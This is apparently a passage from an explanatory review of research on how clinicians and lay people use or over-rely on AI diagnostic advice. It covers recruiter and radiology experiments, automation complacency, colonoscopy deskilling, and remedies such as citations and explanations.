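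The weaker AI seems to have slowed recruiters down more than the better AI made them careless, so the times also don't quite fit the idea that recruiters with the better AI stopped paying attention. They spent about as long on each résumé as recruiters with no AI. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent ten seconds longer, although they didn't open significantly more sections.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own. The recruiters lowered that to 74% by overruling it, so they would have done better to follow it more often. Even recruiters with the perfect AI, which Dell'Acqua had told them was right in more than 99% of cases, overruled it on about 15% of the résumés. Recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time, so the model's assumption that effort reveals the truth didn't hold.

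The results weakly suggest that recruiters accepted more of the better AI's mistakes. If recruiters' decisions matched that AI's advice 74% of the time and were right 74.4% of the time, they must have overruled about half of its mistakes. The same arithmetic implies that recruiters with the weaker AI overruled about 95% of its mistakes, along with nearly a third of its correct recommendations. Per 1,000 résumés, recruiters would have accepted roughly 70 mistakes from the better AI and fewer than 15 from the weaker one. These numbers deserve little weight, because people who were right 72% of the time alone are unlikely to have caught nearly every mistake an AI made. If the pattern is real, recruiters with the weaker AI were hardly more accurate overall than those with the better one because they also rejected more good advice.

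Collins also notes that the two groups received different descriptions as well as different AIs. Dell'Acqua told one group that the AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the other that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The wording alone might have changed how people behaved. Collins doubted that the difference in accuracy would replicate, was more hopeful about the difference in time, and called for a replication. Dell'Acqua's 2022 study is still a working paper, and no direct replication seems to have appeared, with recruiters or with clinicians.

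*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports the closest later test. Lay people judged online whether factual statements were true, sometimes after seeing a probability from an AI based on GPT-4o. With the AI's estimate, they consulted outside sources less, ran fewer Google searches and spent about 45 seconds on each statement instead of 48. These measures of effort fell by 9% to 11%, and people put in less effort when the AI was confident. Their accuracy still rose from 68.9% to 72.3%, because the loss of effort was too small to cancel the benefit of more precise advice.

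Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with the better AI put in nearly 40% less effort than recruiters with the weaker one. They spent only 7% less time than recruiters with no AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their own result with the 40% figure, but given the smaller difference from having no AI, the two studies agree more closely than that contrast suggests. On this evidence, good advice reduces effort modestly. Neither study lasted long enough to show what happens over months of use, and mistakes didn't hurt anyone in either study.

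### Drifting attention

Someone who has decided to check can still fail to notice an error. Research on complacency began with pilots and other operators who supervise machines. In the 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues studied how complacency leaves these operators unprepared when a system that has long worked properly fails for the first time. Aviation researchers worry particularly about loss of situation awareness, as when a pilot using autopilot loses track of the plane's altitude without ever deciding that the altimeter wasn't worth checking.

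A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments examined how people's performance changes as automation does more of a task. In a hospital, for example, software might flag an abnormal reading, combine several readings into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver the treatment through an infusion pump. The meta-analysis ranked the versions of the automation in each experiment by how much they did, and used Kendall's tau to measure whether performance rose or fell with that rank. Tau is 1 if performance always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no relationship.

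| Outcome | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload | −0.24 |

All of these except workload were statistically significant. More automation was associated with better performance in routine use and worse performance when the automation failed. The losses were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. If that carries over to medicine, software that recommends a treatment would be riskier in this respect than software that marks a region of a scan. The tau of −0.34 measures how consistently performance worsened as automation increased, but not by how much.

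The findings apply only indirectly to AI accuracy because the experiments varied how much the automation did, not how often it was right. When the automation broke down completely, participants had to do the task by hand, so they knew it had failed. A radiologist gets no such notice, because a wrong output looks just like a right one. That should make her lapses harder to correct, but the meta-analysis did not measure them.

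In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning raise a more basic objection. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students: two used military personnel, one air traffic controllers and one airline pilots. Of the four, only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance on the main task after a breakdown, and it found no relationship with the amount of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment with licensed operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. More automation made no difference to the operators' performance and was associated with better situation awareness, the opposite of the overall pattern.

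So the evidence for failing attention is strongest in students with a few hours' practice at a laboratory task. Clinicians are trained professionals, so they may not behave the same way. But reading one screening scan after another may resemble a laboratory monitoring task more than running a power plant does. Skitka's flight experiment, which was done with students, is probably a better guide to the kind of errors clinicians make than to how often they make them.

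### A higher threshold for calling something wrong

In the classic experiments on attention, signals appear only briefly, so a person whose mind wanders may miss one for good. A mammogram stays on the screen for as long as the radiologist wants, but even people with unlimited time miss more targets when targets are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether this happens to experts doing their normal work.

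Researchers inserted 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, one at a time into the screening work of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of examinations with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours, where the share with cancer was 50%.

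The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory session. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so experts who were used to finding cancers could see them.

Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a shift in the reader's threshold. When nearly every mammogram is normal, a radiologist needs stronger evidence before she calls an ambiguous shadow abnormal, and she ends her search sooner. A higher threshold should also reduce false alarms, while there is no obvious reason why wandering attention would. False alarms were lower in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27%, though that difference could have been due to chance. Earlier laboratory research by Gur and colleagues also suggests a threshold shift, because prevalence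 changed radiologists' confidence ratings but not their AUC.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, which unavoidably weakens the comparison. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought the patients were real, which would have reduced misses in the clinic. But a working clinic also has interruptions and a queue of other cases, which may have caused some of the extra misses.

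Raising the threshold for calling a scan abnormal can be logical when cancer is rare. Suppose a certain kind of shadow is nine times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. If half the women have cancer, a woman with this shadow has a 90% chance of having it. If only 1% do, her chance is about 8%. A radiologist who only wants to be right as often as possible should call the scan abnormal in the first case and normal in the second. But she should still recall the woman in the second case. Discounting rare events is usually sensible, but it is harmful in screening because missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary test.

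Extending this from rare cancers to rare AI errors is an inference, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a clinician notices a detail that conflicts with the AI's answer, and such details are nine times as common when the AI is wrong as when it is right. The chance that the AI is wrong is then 50% if the system is 90% accurate, but only about 8% if it is 99% accurate. The detail would make her stop and think with the weaker system, but it gives her little reason to overrule the stronger one. Deferring to the stronger system would usually be right and would keep her total errors down, but she would miss a larger share of its mistakes.

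In the screening example at the start, only about 0.2% of the women whom the test didn't flag have cancer. A radiologist who knows this is looking for something even rarer than the cancers in the experiment by Evans and colleagues, so she would probably miss more of the cancers that the AI missed. A more sensitive test would make those cancers rarer still. It is unclear how many more she would miss. Evans and colleagues thought that raising prevalence from 0.3% to 1% was too small a change to affect how radiologists read. If they were right, a fall from 1% to 0.2% may not matter much either.

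The mammography experiment had no equivalent of an AI's false alarms, so it provides less direct evidence about them. No published clinical experiment seems to have compared how clinicians respond to the same wrong advice from a more accurate system and a less accurate one. The dermatology experiment by Groh and colleagues came closest, but its published results don't separate responses to correct and incorrect advice.

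### Learning from outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether seeing patients' outcomes corrects clinicians who trust a system too much, under conditions that should have made learning easy. Across two online experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had labeled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half barely sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and found out immediately whether the patient had recovered.

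The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

The next table gives the physicians' average ratings and the number of patients they treated. It also gives the number of recoveries a typical physician would have seen among the 30 patients with each label, based on how many were treated.

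| Drug and AI label | Patients treated | Recovered after treatment | Recovered without treatment | All who recovered | Rating of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug, "high" | 26.8 | 18.8 | 0.6 | 19.4 | 69.5 |
| Effective drug, "low" | 16.7 | 11.7 | 2.7 | 14.4 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug, "high" | 23.5 | 16.4 | 4.6 | 21.0 | 67.6 |
| Useless drug, "low" | 11.0 | 7.7 | 13.3 | 21.0 | 47.2 |

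Physicians treated far more of the patients labeled "high" and thought the drug worked better for those patients. On average, they also believed that the drug worked, although it was ineffective.

The physicians' own decisions helped to hide the AI's mistake. In the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 patients with a "high" label recovered, compared with about 14 of those with a "low" label. This difference arose only because the physicians had treated fewer patients with a "low" label, but it made the labels look correct. To detect the mistake, a physician had to look at treated patients alone and notice that seven in ten recovered in both groups. In the second experiment, she had to notice that untreated patients did just as well as treated ones, but she had left only six or seven patients with a "high" label untreated, too few for a good comparison. Physicians who gave the drug to more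 of the patients with a "low" label also tended to rate it more highly for them, which fits this explanation, though Vinas and colleagues caution that their design can't prove it.

Only the physicians in the first experiment rated the AI itself. After seeing 60 patients' outcomes contradict its classification, they rated the classification's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, where 3 meant neutral and 4 somewhat reliable. Those who gave higher ratings did not rely on the AI's labels more than the others did. A hospital that surveys its staff about their trust in a system might therefore learn little about how they use it.

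These results overstate how easily doctors would go wrong with a real patient. The physicians had only the label to go on, with no history, examination or test results, and they were not told whether the AI had been validated. They may have assumed that it had, which would usually be sensible. The effect may not be specific to AI, since the same researchers had found the same pattern in lay people in experiments that did not present the labels as the work of an AI.

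In other ways, though, the experiment was much easier than practice. The physicians learned every patient's outcome immediately, and the AI's labels were wrong in a simple, constant way. A radiologist who accepts an AI's "normal" result may not learn for years whether it was right. Some of the mammograms that Evans and colleagues used were taken one to two years before screening found the cancer, and radiologists had originally read them as negative. By the time someone discovers such a mistake, the radiologist may not remember the scan, and the hospital may have replaced the software.

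Feedback in practice is also one-sided. In the screening example, follow-up tests would reveal the 99 false alarms within weeks, while the two missed cancers would stay hidden until the next examination or until the women developed symptoms. A radiologist who learns from this feedback will conclude that the software raises too many alarms and that its "normal" results are safe. She will then check the "normal" results least carefully, even though they include the missed cancers.

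A clinician who checks less also sees less of the evidence that would have led her to check more. Suppose the AI is wrong about 20 of every 1,000 patients, and the clinician catches 80% of its mistakes among the cases she examines properly. If she examines half of all cases, she finds eight mistakes per 1,000 patients. If she comes to trust the AI more and examines only a tenth, she finds fewer than two. To her, the AI now seems to make a fifth as many mistakes as before, although its accuracy hasn't changed.

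## How clinician expertise changes the effect

Rejecting wrong advice takes knowledge as well as attention. When software marks a blood vessel as a nodule, an experienced radiologist can follow the vessel through neighbouring CT slices and see that it continues, unlike a nodule. A trainee may see only a white spot, so she has less reason to reject the mark. She also makes more mistakes on her own, so she has more to gain from correct advice.

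Suppose a junior doctor is right in 60% of cases, a consultant is right in 90%, and both use an AI that is right in 90%, with all errors independent. Out of 1,000 cases, the AI would be right when the junior doctor was wrong in 360, and wrong when she was right in 60. For the consultant, both numbers would be 90. If the junior doctor accepts 80% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice in these disagreements, she corrects 288 errors and makes 36 new ones. If the consultant accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, she corrects 63 errors and makes 27 new ones.

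The junior doctor has four times as many errors to correct as the consultant, but fewer right answers that wrong advice could change. She makes more induced errors than the consultant only if she accepts wrong advice more than 1.5 times as often. The common claim that novices lose most from wrong advice could mean that they abandon a larger share of their right answers or that they make more induced errors, and the first can be true without the second.

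### Radiologists and other physicians

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) mentioned earlier. In it, 27 radiologists at three levels of experience assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

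Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category almost 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and less than 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, the figures were 82% and 45.5%. Wrong suggestions misled radiologists at every experience level. As in the other mammography study, the cases with wrong suggestions may also have been harder.

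The most experienced radiologists were about two percentage points more accurate than the inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestion was right, and more than 25 points more accurate when it was wrong. A more accurate AI can therefore make inexperienced radiologists look almost as good as experienced ones. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the experiment, the inexperienced radiologists would average about 62% correct and the most experienced about 71%. If the AI were right 95% of the time and everyone responded to its suggestions in the same way, the averages would be 77% and 80%. But when the AI got a mammogram wrong, the most experienced radiologists would still be more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to choose the right category.

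Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, found less difference between experts and others. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants believed it came from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but its supposed source made no significant difference to either group's accuracy.

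Radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians were about 38 points more accurate. The radiologists did better with both kinds of advice, and when the advice was wrong, they still made the right diagnosis about half the time, compared with about 38% for the others. Expertise had narrowed the gap between good and bad advice in the mammography experiment, but it did not do so here.

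Gaube and colleagues also looked for physicians who were especially easy to mislead. They found that 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, while 28% of radiologists and 17% of the others were right both times. None of the traits they measured, including years of experience, predicted who would be misled. But two cases are too few to show whether some physicians are consistently easier to mislead. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, a quarter would fail both times and a quarter would succeed both times. If the other physicians each had a 38% chance, 39% would fail both times and 14% would succeed both times. The actual results are only slightly more spread out than these, so there may be no distinct group of easily misled physicians.

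### Gains and losses in the same people

Neither experiment shows how the participants would have done without advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, 259 participants diagnosed the same 21 eardrum images twice in one sitting, first alone and then with invented AI suggestions. The table divides the results by clinical experience.

| Experience | Accuracy when the AI was right, before and after | Accuracy when the AI was wrong, before and after | Net share of right answers lost to wrong advice |
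|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% | 51% |
| Up to 5 years | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% | 40% |
| 6 to 10 years | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% | 36% |
| 11 years or more | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% | 36% |

All four groups gained about as much from right advice. With wrong advice, the students lost half of their right answers and the most experienced physicians lost about a third. In percentage points, however, the most experienced physicians lost the most (20), because they had more right answers to lose. They were still the most accurate group after seeing the wrong advice. These losses were measured on only three images, and only 34 participants had 11 or more years of experience, so the differences between groups are rough estimates.

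*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) used a real model and found much larger gains among junior doctors. Three otology professors, five senior residents and five junior residents classified 100 endoscope images of eardrums as showing chronic otitis media, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later, they saw the images again with the model's answers, 95 of which were correct.

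| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 79% | 65% | 54% |
| Accuracy with AI | 90% | 94% | 87% |
| Advice accepted when it differed from the first diagnosis | 66% | 84% | 80% |
| – when the AI was right | at least 76% | at least 90% | at least 82% |
| – when the AI was wrong | at most 15% | at most 26% | at most 53% |
| Errors corrected | 48 of 300 readings | 155 of 500 | 181 of 500 |
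| Correct diagnoses lost | 15 of 300 | 11 of 500 | 20 of 500 |

Yi and colleagues report acceptance only for all disagreements together, so the separate limits for right and wrong advice are derived from their counts of accepted and rejected suggestions that ended in a correct diagnosis. Based on these limits, the professors seem to have been best at spotting the model's mistakes, and the junior residents not much better than chance. But the model was wrong on only five images, so the figures for wrong advice are based on fewer than 20 readings in each group.

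The senior residents ended up more accurate than the professors because they accepted more of the correct advice. The professors rejected 26 suggestions and misdiagnosed 15 of those cases. They would have been right 95% of the time if they had accepted every suggestion. Their skill at spotting wrong advice helped little because the model was so seldom wrong.

Across all the readings, the clinicians corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the model had agreed with the clinician's correct first answer, so it can't have misled them. Yi and colleagues attribute these 33 cases to ordinary inconsistency between two readings three months apart. They also suggest that the AI may have led professors to see fluid behind healthy eardrums, but their own counts offer little support for this, because the model was wrong in at most four of the 15 cases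 in which a professor abandoned a correct diagnosis.

The gains may be exaggerated because everyone read the images alone first and with AI second, and may have learned something in between. Readers spent a median of only three seconds on each image. The researchers also excluded every image on which two otologists disagreed, which probably removed the cases hardest for the model.

### Lay people and primary-care clinicians

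Orson Xu of Columbia University, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and colleagues tested both clinicians and people with no medical training in a study of skin disease published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 people took part, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that lay people became more accurate with AI, but largely because they deferred to it. When a language model explained the AI's prediction, they trusted the explanation whether it was right or wrong, and they were more confident in their wrong answers. But wrong assistance did not mislead primary-care clinicians. Columbia DBMI is slightly more cautious, saying the effect of persuasive explanations fades sharply but not completely with clinical training.

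Ghassemi told MIT News that wrong advice hurt lay people's performance more than right advice helped it, but that they still gained overall because the models were very good. Whether such users benefit therefore depends on the AI's accuracy. If, for example, a wrong suggestion lowers their accuracy by 20 points and a right one raises it by 10, they gain on average only when the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time.

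The study can't show how much of the contrast was due to training, because the two groups did different tasks. Lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while clinicians had the harder task of listing possible diagnoses. A list gives some protection, since a clinician can add a wrong suggestion without removing the right answer. The primary-care physicians in the dermatology experiment by Groh and colleagues also wrote lists and, like the clinicians in this study, seldom replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion. The breast radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues were specialists in their task, but they had to choose a single category, and wrong suggestions often misled them.

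Xu's explanation is that clinicians check the AI's answer against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use it to form an opinion. The study offers some support for this, because people deferred more when they saw the AI's explanation before making their own diagnosis. If Xu is right, a specialist who sees the AI's mark as soon as she opens the scan may lose some of the advantage her training should give her.

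### Job title, skill and confidence

Within a single profession, experience has been a poor predictor of who benefits from AI. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays and found that neither their experience nor their performance without AI reliably predicted how much AI helped them. Readers' characteristics also made no significant difference in the chest radiograph study by Lee and colleagues.

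As in the melanoma study, luck in the unaided reading can make weaker readers appear to gain more than they do. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reduces this problem by measuring each radiologist's skill on one set of cases and improvement on another. The preprint uses the same public data as Yu and colleagues, but includes all 227 radiologists, who assessed 324 patients for findings such as pneumonia and rib fractures.

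Martin also measured whether the radiologists' confidence matched their accuracy. For each finding, a radiologist gave the probability that it was present. Martin counted anything above 50% as a yes, and treated the probability of the chosen answer as the radiologist's confidence. Someone who puts the chance of pneumonia at 20% is 80% confident that there is none. A radiologist whose average confidence is 97% but who is right 90% of the time has a gap of seven points, and a smaller gap means better calibration.

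AI raised the radiologists' average accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Less accurate radiologists tended to gain more, but when skill was considered alone, this association just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). It became clearer once Martin also accounted for calibration. Among equally calibrated radiologists, those whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained about 0.7 percentage points more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 0.5 points more. Under the model, a radiologist one standard deviation below average in accuracy and one above in calibration would gain about 1.7 points, while a radiologist with the opposite traits would lose about 0.7.

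The result for skill is more robust than the result for calibration. When Martin gave every radiologist equal weight, skill remained significant but calibration narrowly did not (p = 0.054). The association was weaker still (p = 0.24) with a different measure of calibration, which groups answers by confidence level. Neither result was significant in a smaller sample of 140 radiologists. Martin was also testing a theory he had helped develop in an earlier experiment, in which lay people guessed the ages of people in photographs.

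A radiologist can be well calibrated on average and still not know which of her answers are wrong. Suppose two radiologists are each right in 900 of 1,000 cases. One is 90% confident every time. The other is 99% confident in 800 cases, of which she gets 792 right, and 54% confident in the remaining 200, of which she gets 108 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second knows which 200 cases to consult the AI about. Martin's data also combine right and wrong advice, so they show who gains overall but not who is better at resisting the AI's mistakes.

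Skill on the task is probably the most useful of the three variables for predicting overall gains. It explains why residents gained so much more than professors in the ear-endoscopy study, and Xu and colleagues found that the people who deferred most to the AI were those who had performed worst without it. Job title can substitute for a measure of skill when the groups differ greatly in skill, as residents and professors did. Knowing which of one's answers are doubtful should matter most for resisting wrong advice, but the evidence for that is still mostly theoretical.

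In colonoscopy, experience can be a poor measure of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) compared Norwegian endoscopists who had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies with others who had done more. Before they had AI, the less experienced group found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of patients and the more experienced group in 28.3%. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the less experienced group may have looked more carefully or overestimated the size of polyps. With AI, the less experienced group's rate rose to 39.5%, while the more experienced group's did not improve.

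Other trials disagree about who benefits:

- In a German trial with ten endoscopists who had each done more than 10,000 colonoscopies, heise online's *Colonoscopy study* reports that AI made no significant difference. They found adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, in 34.5% of patients with AI and 32.9% without.
- The Danish trial in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (2025) found a significant gain among experts, from 47.3% to 59.9%, but not among non-experts.
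- A study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals found gains whatever the endoscopist's skill, according to Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*.

In the Danish study, detection rose by 12.5 points across all endoscopists and by 12.6 among experts. Non-experts must therefore either have gained about as much or have been too few to affect the total, so the result does not show that they gained less. The Norwegian, Danish and American studies all used versions of GI Genius, so the software probably explains little of their disagreement. Differences in patients and in how endoscopists used the software are more likely causes.

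### Whether skills fade with use

Working with AI may change a clinician's own skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The centres used the software only on some days, so the study could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. All 19 endoscopists were experts, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each and an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

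When working without AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Since the software was off, they can't have been counting on it to catch what they missed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use had made them less focused and less motivated when they worked without it. Three months seems a short time for such experienced people to forget what an adenoma looks like, so it is more plausible that they searched less carefully.

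The fall in unaided detection also affects how to judge the software. In the months after its introduction, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without, an apparent benefit of about three points. The rate with AI was still about three points below the 28.4% found before the software arrived, although that difference was not significant after statistical adjustment. A trial that compares assisted and unaided work in the same months could overstate the benefit if using AI has already made clinicians worse at working without it.

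But the lower rate with AI could instead mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline. They could not fully adjust for why patients had a colonoscopy, because 37% had no recorded reason.

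Other details make the result even less certain. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a change that could be due to chance. The five women did about a quarter of the colonoscopies but account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. The decline was also steepest at the centres with the highest initial rates, which would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

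In the Norwegian study, which looked for the same effect, 13 endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They did 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Among the six more experienced endoscopists, the share of patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced endoscopists, it was 31.9% before and 36.3% after. Neither change was significant.

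For the experienced group, the odds of finding such a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, so the Norwegian results are evidence against a lasting loss of that size. A smaller loss is still possible, since the lower limit would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%. The result for the less experienced group is harder to interpret. Well over a year of added practice between the first and last phases could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of the group did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

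Both studies could be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so the effect may be real but temporary. The size of the growths may matter too. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so any loss must have been mainly in less serious growths. The Norwegian study did not count polyps under 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline limited to them.

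Longer use of AI has not produced a clear decline in adenoma detection without it. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2026), Okumura and colleagues analysed 4,712 patients and found that detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. Endoscopists who already had high detection rates improved. However, Pedersen and colleagues note that the study covered three years, long enough for skills gained through ordinary practice to offset any loss caused by AI.

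Beginners who learn with AI might fail to develop a skill. However, in the only direct comparison among these studies, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), trainees taught with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those taught conventionally. The study followed only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

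## Ways to help clinicians catch wrong advice

Anything that makes clinicians more sceptical of an AI system should stop some of them from following its mistakes. It may also lead them to reject good advice, which does more harm as the system becomes more accurate.

In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions with independent errors, the clinician is right 85% of the time and the AI 95%, so only the AI is right in 142.5 cases and only she is in 42.5. If a warning makes her reject an extra 10% of the advice in both groups, she avoids about four induced errors but loses about 14 corrections. To lower her total errors, the warning would have to reduce the share of wrong advice she follows by more than 3.4 percentage points for every point by which it reduces the share of right advice she follows. If the AI's accuracy is A and hers is p, this break-even ratio is

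A(1−p) / (p(1−A))

| AI accuracy | Only the AI is right | Only the clinician is right | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 135 | 85 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 142.5 | 42.5 | 3.4 |
| 99% | 148.5 | 8.5 | 17.5 |

The same warning can therefore reduce total errors with a 90% accurate system and increase them with a 99% accurate one. When the AI is very accurate, general caution causes too many new errors, so a remedy has to help clinicians recognise which outputs are wrong. The ratio gives all errors equal weight, so a warning that increases total errors might still be acceptable if the errors it prevented were worse than those it caused.

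### Citations

Some language models cite sources for their answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a library of documents, such as clinical guidelines, and passes the most relevant passages to the model. The model bases its answer on them and lists the ones it used. In principle, a physician can check the answer by reading a paragraph instead of working out the diagnosis again.

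*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) tested how physicians use such citations. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions. After answering each one, they saw the answer of a system called CORA and the passages it cited. They marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, an open model that hospitals can run on their own computers. The published counts imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time.

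The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 errors and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, although CORA had agreed with the right answer in 6 of those 23. Physicians had rejected right advice in 61 of the 128 errors that remained. Copying all of CORA's answers would have left 92 errors.

How the physicians responded to CORA depended heavily on whether they thought its citations supported its answer.

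| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support correct advice, physicians were more than twice as likely to accept it. But they also gave up nearly two-thirds of their correct answers when the advice was wrong.

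The second row is based on only 48 decisions, so the percentages are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals run from 17% to 53% with a supportive citation and from 79% to 100% without one. The researchers also did not randomise whether a citation seemed supportive. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. They were told to judge the passages separately from the answer, which is hard to do.

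Giving weight to the citations was also reasonable. When CORA and the physician disagreed and one of them was right, CORA was right in 84% of cases where a citation seemed supportive and in 67% of the others. If physicians had responded to all 219 of these disagreements as they did when no citation seemed supportive, they would have made about 4 induced errors but corrected only 58 of their own. If they had always responded as they did when a citation seemed supportive, they would have made about 31 induced errors and corrected 131 of their own. That is about eight times as many induced errors, but 46 fewer errors in total.

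So citations could reduce total errors while making the AI's remaining mistakes harder to catch. The experiment couldn't test this because every physician saw citations. A second look alone might also have corrected some errors, though probably not many, because on the 44 occasions when CORA and the physician were both wrong at first, the physician never reached the right answer.

A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems could warn physicians when the search found little, or indicate whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject. Systems could also require an explicit check before a physician changes an answer. These ideas are untested. A proper test would randomly pair right and wrong answers with passages that prove them, passages that are only about the same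 subject, passages that contradict them, or no passage at all.

### Explanations and example cases

In Jabbour's study, biased models made clinicians less accurate, and explanations did not restore that accuracy. Results elsewhere are mixed. The 2026 scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Explanations improved performance in five, had no effect in six and worsened it in two. In two studies, explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI.

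An experiment published in 2024 compared two ways of explaining an AI's advice. Between April and September 2022, 220 US physicians, including 132 radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two, chosen at random. Some physicians saw local explanations, which were boxes around the suspicious area. The others saw global explanations, which compared the patient's X-ray with a typical example of the suggested disease.

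| Explanation | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Local (box on the X-ray) | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Global (typical example) | 85.3% | 26.1% |

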